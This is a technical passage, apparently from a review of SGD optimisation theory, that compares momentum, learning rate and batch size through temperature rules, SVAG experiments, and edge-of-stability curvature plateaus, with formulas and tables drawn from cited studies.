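Sadrtdinov and colleagues regard the law for the length as a sanity check, since it follows directly from the dynamics. They put more weight on a Maxwell relation, a thermodynamic identity that links the entropy to the other variables. For training with a fixed learning rate it reads

∂(entropy)/∂(log η) − ∂(entropy)/∂(log λ) = (d − 1)/2.

They recorded the weights every 25 steps of a run and estimated the entropy from 1,000 weight vectors for the ResNets and 4,000 for four-layer convolutional networks. They then fitted a smooth surface to the estimates. The largest relative error was 3.0% for a thin ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters on CIFAR-10 and 5.6% for one on CIFAR-100. For the convolutional networks it was 17.6% and 23.3%, mostly because of errors near the edges of the tested ranges.

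These numbers depend on the length law more than they appear to. The entropy of the weights is the entropy of their direction plus (d − 1) log r. If the distribution of directions depends on η and λ only through their product, its entropy cancels in the difference, leaving only the change in (d − 1) log r. Since r is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4) when the product is fixed, this change equals (d − 1)/2. The relation therefore tests how the length scales and which combination of settings controls the direction. It would also hold for non-Gibbs distributions of directions, and a biased entropy estimate could satisfy it too, provided the bias depends only on ηλ.

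Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested directly whether free energy is minimised in a simulation with three parameters and isotropic noise, and found that it was. They did not attempt this test on networks, because the modified loss, which takes the place of energy there, has no known formula.

As in the free-energy experiments, the gas analogy applies only if the noise persists. In a ResNet-18 wide enough to fit all of CIFAR-10, the loss, the weight norm and the gradient noise stabilised only at the three highest values of η/r². At lower values, the loss and the noise were still falling at the end of training, so those runs had no stationary distribution to compare with a gas.

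## Controlled comparisons of momentum, learning rate and batch size

If the stationary distribution influences which solution SGD reaches, runs with the same temperature τ = η/(2(1−β)S) should end with similar curvature and test accuracy, whatever the values of η, β and S. Several groups have tested this by changing one setting and matching or retuning the others. Temperature predicts these outcomes well when batches are small but poorly when they are large, and part of its success comes from an effect that the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model leaves out.

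### The noise-scale rule

Smith and Le (2017) proposed the rule in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Treating plain SGD as a stochastic differential equation, they found that a single number sets the strength of its noise. They called it the noise scale:

g = η(N/S − 1) ≈ ηN/S.

"A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent" predicts that there is a best batch size at a fixed learning rate η, proportional to both η and the number of training examples N, and its experiments agree with this. The paper argues that noise drives the parameters towards minima with high Bayesian evidence, a measure that penalises sharp minima but does not depend on how the model is parametrised. With momentum, the noise scale becomes 2Nτ, where τ is the temperature.

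Early tests often changed the batch size and kept everything else fixed. Keskar and co-workers did this and found that large batches end in sharper minima with worse test error, though data augmentation removed the difference in error in their own experiments. Shallue and colleagues (2018) discuss problems with such comparisons in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They retuned η, β and any learning-rate schedule at every batch size, usually with 100 trials each, on seven image and text datasets. The effective learning rate that reached a target validation error in the fewest steps tended to rise with the batch size, but not always in proportion, and in some cases it fell. On two small image datasets, when training ran long enough to exhaust any improvement, the batch size made almost no difference to the best error.

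However, the fastest setting need not give the best final accuracy. Smith, Elsen and De (2020) studied final accuracy in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* by training a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with extra-wide layers, on CIFAR-10 with momentum. They trained for 9,765 steps at every batch size and searched for the best learning rate each time. The table gives some of their results, with the temperature calculated from the best effective learning rate.

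| Batch size | Best η/(1−β) | τ | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 0.0078 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.0020 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 32 | 0.0010 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 32 | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

The largest batch reached a lower training loss than batches of 2,048, but its test accuracy was five points lower, so a failure to fit the training data doesn't explain the gap. This is good evidence that batch noise helps generalisation. It is weaker evidence for the temperature rule, because the best run at a batch size of 8,192 had a quarter of the temperature of the best run at 16,384 and its accuracy was two points higher.

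Smith and colleagues also found that noise matters early in training. As they lengthened training from 50 to 6,400 epochs with batches of 64, the initial learning rate that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2, while the one that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best final rate for test accuracy fell quickly as training got longer, but the best initial rate hardly changed. The temperature that helps therefore occurs long before the end of training, so its benefit cannot come from drawing the final parameters from the stationary distribution at that temperature.

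### Momentum at equal effective learning rate

At small batch sizes, momentum makes little difference once the effective learning rates match. Smith and colleagues trained the same network for 200 epochs with and without momentum. Both methods had the same best accuracy and best effective learning rate at batch sizes up to about 512. Beyond that, the best learning rate for plain SGD stopped rising and its accuracy fell, while momentum allowed higher effective learning rates and better accuracy. Shallue and colleagues saw the same pattern in the number of steps needed to reach a target error.

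Wang and colleagues tested their equivalence theorems in the same way. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with β = 0.9, searched for the best η at each batch size, and ran plain SGD at η/(1−β). The two performed comparably at a batch size of 1,024, but momentum did clearly better at larger ones. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on five text-classification tasks with batches of 2 to 8 and 512 examples per class. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five random subsets of the data. For the last two columns, they added a short task-specific prompt to the input.

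| Task | Plain SGD | Momentum | Plain SGD, prompt | Momentum, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| SST-5 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| SNLI | 87.7 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| TREC | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

The largest difference is 0.7 points in favour of momentum, on SNLI, but with a prompt, momentum is 0.6 points worse on the same task. The table compares each method at its own best settings. In separate runs at matched effective learning rates (0.001 with momentum and 0.01 without), the training curves also stayed close on average.

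#### Removing the effect of finite steps

Momentum's advantage at large batches could come from smoother noise or from better handling of steep directions. Wang and colleagues separated the two with SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient), a method that Li and co-workers introduced in 2021 to simulate the diffusion limit of SGD. SVAG replaces K steps at learning rate η with Kℓ steps at η/ℓ, and replaces each batch gradient with a combination of two independent ones:

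ĝ = r₁ĝ₁ + r₂ĝ₂,  with r₁ = ½(1 − √(2ℓ−1)) and r₂ = ½(1 + √(2ℓ−1)).

The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient does not change. Their squares add up to ℓ, so the noise variance grows by a factor of ℓ. The noise accumulated over the whole run is proportional to (η/ℓ)² × ℓ × Kℓ = η²K, the same as before. The error from finite steps is proportional to (η/ℓ)² × Kℓ, so it falls by a factor of ℓ.

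They applied this to a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512, at the learning rate that was best for momentum.

| Amplification ℓ | Plain SGD | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 89.35% | 92.68% |
| 4 | 91.96% | 91.94% |

Under SVAG, momentum's 3.3-point lead disappears, mostly because plain SGD improves. Momentum loses 0.7 points, which may be no more than the variation between runs. If the advantage came from smoother noise, it should have survived, since SVAG does not change the accumulated noise. The advantage came from finite steps, which the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model leaves out.

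### Where the curvature settles

In full-batch gradient descent, a network's largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit 2/η, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. Cohen and co-workers described this "edge of stability" in 2021. With momentum, they found that the curvature hovers at 2(1+β)/η, the additive-noise stability limit derived earlier. In small-batch training, the curvature stops rising well below these levels.

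*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports that Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η under plain SGD and settled there for every batch size tested. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. The paper computes this as a ratio of averages, while the later work on momentum averages the ratio. The largest full-batch curvature settled lower for smaller batches.

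A quantity that settles at 2/η is not enough to show instability. Yaida's second stationary relation makes the average of ĝᵀHĝ equal to 2/η times the average squared length of the full gradient whenever the loss of plain SGD has stopped changing, even in a shallow quadratic bowl. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore stop a run, change one setting slightly and continue. Raising the learning rate in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck stationary state only moves the average loss up to a new level, whereas at an instability it makes the loss spike and the parameters jump to a flatter region, which researchers call a catapult.

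#### Two plateaus with momentum

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) extend this to momentum in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared-error loss, and varied η, β and S. Batch Sharpness rose early in training and then levelled off near

- 2(1−β)/η for small batches, which on this dataset means up to about 16 examples
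- 2(1+β)/η for large batches

At intermediate batch sizes, the plateau rose steadily with the batch size, and much ordinary CIFAR-10 training falls in this range. For η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, the plateau is 50 for small batches and 950 for large ones, compared with 500 for plain SGD at the same η. Momentum therefore lowers the permitted curvature when batches are small and raises it when they are large.

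The restarts support interpreting the plateau as a stability limit. For a run with η = 0.004, β = 0.9 and S = 16, raising β to 0.95 lowers the predicted plateau from 50 to 25, and raising η to 0.0067 lowers it to 30. Both changes produced a spike in the loss, after which Batch Sharpness settled near the new predicted level. Reducing the batch size also produced a spike. Because this change leaves the full-batch loss and its Hessian unchanged, the largest full-batch curvature cannot set the limit. The opposite changes let Batch Sharpness start rising again, except in a network with batches of 512 that had already converged.

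Andreyev and colleagues also compared momentum at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 with plain SGD at η = 0.01, both with batches of 4. Batch Sharpness settled at 200 in both runs, and the largest full-batch curvature was about the same. But the two runs ended about as far from each other as from their starting point, and the networks made different predictions on test images. The equivalence theorems concern distributions over many runs, so this result is not evidence against them. Two runs of plain SGD with different batches would also move apart, and Andreyev and colleagues accept that the two methods may still match statistically.

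### Noise that multiplies the fluctuations

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model has no limit that depends on the batch size, because its noise is equally strong everywhere. In a real network, as in the regression models treated earlier, batches differ in curvature, so the noise grows with the distance θ from the minimum. If the batch curvature along one direction has mean h and variance s², this variation acts like extra gradient noise of variance s²q, where q is the variance of θ.

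The exact calculation for the heavy-ball update then goes through with c/S + s²q in place of c/S. Solving for q gives

q = (τc/h) / (1 − ηh/(2(1+β)) − ηs²/(2(1−β)h)).

The variance is finite only if the denominator is positive:

1/η > h/(2(1+β)) + s²/(2(1−β)h).

This is the condition for mean-square stability, meaning that the average of θ² stays bounded. Andreyev and colleagues derive it from the same recursion. The additive noise c appears only in the numerator of q, so it can widen the distribution but never make it diverge. Varying curvature can make it diverge because the noise it adds grows with the displacement, which increases the displacement further. Momentum loosens the part of the limit that comes from finite steps by a factor of 1 + β and tightens the part from varying curvature by a factor of 1/(1−β).

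Now write s² = ρh²/S, where ρ is the relative variance of the curvature of single examples, as before. The condition becomes

h < 1/(ρτ + η/(2(1+β))).

For small batches, the temperature sets the largest stable curvature, 1/(ρτ). It does so because sharper minima are unstable, not because a Gibbs distribution gives flat minima more weight. For large batches, the second term dominates and the temperature no longer matters. The two terms are equal at a batch size of ρ(1+β)/(1−β), which is ρ for plain SGD and 19ρ at β = 0.9. Momentum therefore extends the range of batch sizes over which the temperature rule should work, in agreement with the Wide-ResNet experiments. With ρ = 2, the formula gives the regression limits tabulated earlier.

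The formula also accounts for the SVAG result. Replacing η with η/ℓ and s² with ℓs² divides the contribution of finite steps to the denominator of q by ℓ and leaves the contribution of varying curvature unchanged. For large ℓ, the remaining contribution depends on η and β only through the effective learning rate, so momentum should lose its advantage, as it did in the experiment.

#### From the formula to Batch Sharpness

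In the small-batch regime the condition is s²/h < 2(1−β)/η, where h is the mean of the curvature and s² is its variance. The right side is the plateau that Andreyev and colleagues measured, but the left side is not Batch Sharpness. The two are nearly equal when a few batches account for all the curvature. If a fraction p of batches has curvature K and the rest have none, then h = pK and s²/h = (1−p)K, which is close to K for small p. K is also the curvature of each of those batches along its own gradient. The full-batch curvature, pK, can be much lower.

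For models with many parameters, Andreyev and colleagues prove that when η is small and the variation between batches dominates, the stability condition for momentum reduces to that of plain SGD at η/(1−β). Their proof discards terms of order η²h²/(1−β)³. In one of their runs, with η = 0.01, β = 0.9 and S = 16, the largest curvature settled at about 12.8, which makes this quantity about 16, so the expansion is unreliable there. The one-dimensional formula needs no expansion, and for the same run its finite-step part is only 3% of the limit, which supports their conclusion.

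For plain SGD, Andreyev and Beneventano proved that the batch gradients grow exponentially on the local quadratic approximation if Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. No such theorem exists for SGD with momentum.

Andreyev and Beneventano conclude that standard diffusion models cannot describe where SGD settles, which is true of models with constant noise, including the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. But a diffusion whose noise grows with distance from the minimum, like the one that produced the Student's t-distribution earlier, captures the part of the limit due to varying curvature and misses only the part due to finite steps.

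### Why the full-batch curvature sits below 2/η

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower full-batch curvature of plain SGD without using variation in the curvature. Their argument builds on work by Damian and co-workers on full-batch gradient descent. Two effects change the largest curvature:

- Ordinary training raises it by ηp per step, where p measures how strongly the downhill direction leads to higher curvature.
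- Oscillations of size x along the sharpest direction lower it by ηkx²/2 per step, through the third derivative of the loss. Here k is the squared length of the gradient of the largest curvature.

For the curvature to stay level, the average of x² must equal 2p/k. Without noise, only an instability can keep up oscillations of that size, so the curvature sits at 2/η. Gradient noise supplies some of the oscillation, so less instability is needed. If the batch noise has variance σ² along the sharpest direction, the curvature settles near

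2/η − ηkσ²/(4p).

This argument applies the exact variance formula for plain SGD in reverse, with the size of the fluctuations fixed and the curvature adjusting until it produces them. Liao and colleagues do not treat momentum, but substituting the heavy-ball variance into the same argument gives a level of 2(1+β)/η and a gap that is 1/(1−β) times larger at the same η.

The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. For a fully connected network, the largest curvature settled at 207.8 with the full batch and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the values were 202 and 131. The theory predicts that the gap between the full-batch and small-batch values is proportional to 1/S, and the fitted power for the fully connected network was −1.27. The predicted size of the gap is sensitive to how p is measured, so the experiments test its scaling more than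 its size. Andreyev and Beneventano measured the gap from 2/η over a wider range of settings and found no consistent power law.

Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD with batches of 16 to full-batch gradient descent with artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which preserves the differences in curvature between batches, lowered the plateau, but noise of equal strength in every direction and independent noise in each parameter did not. This favours varying curvature as the explanation, but it does not rule out the account of Liao and colleagues. Batch noise is concentrated in the steep directions, and the two kinds of artificial noise that failed lack this alignment, so they may have put too little noise along the sharpest direction. A cleaner test would inject noise with the full covariance C/S but no variation in curvature.

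### Does momentum find flatter minima?

The result of a comparison depends on which hyperparameters are held fixed. The table gives the predicted plateaus of Batch Sharpness for three runs. These plateaus are upper limits, which a network reaches only if training raises its curvature that far.

| Run | Effective learning rate | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD, η = 0.001 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
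| Momentum, η = 0.001, β = 0.9 | 0.01 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Plain SGD, η = 0.01 | 0.01 | 200 | 200 |

At fixed η and small batches, adding momentum lowers the ceiling tenfold, which is what Andreyev and colleagues mean when they say that momentum favours flatter regions. At a fixed effective learning rate, adding momentum leaves the ceiling unchanged for small batches and raises it 19-fold for large ones. Anyone who adds momentum and then retunes η for small batches will end up near the old effective learning rate, as Smith and colleagues did, so most of the flattening will disappear.

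Few of these comparisons examine whether flatter regions also have better test accuracy. Smith and colleagues, Shallue and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues compare test performance but not curvature. The Batch Sharpness experiments and those of Liao and colleagues measure curvature, and Andreyev and colleagues leave its effect on performance to future work. Damian, Ma and Lee measure both in their label-noise runs, but do not vary momentum at a fixed effective learning rate.

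In the ResNet-32 experiment with large batches of 512, plain SGD and momentum had the same effective learning rate, so momentum had the higher ceiling on curvature. Yet its test accuracy was 3.3 points higher. A low ceiling can hurt accuracy if it comes from an instability that disrupts training. Separating this harm from any benefit of low curvature would require varying β at fixed η/(1−β) and fixed S, on both sides of the crossover batch size, and measuring curvature and test accuracy in the same runs.
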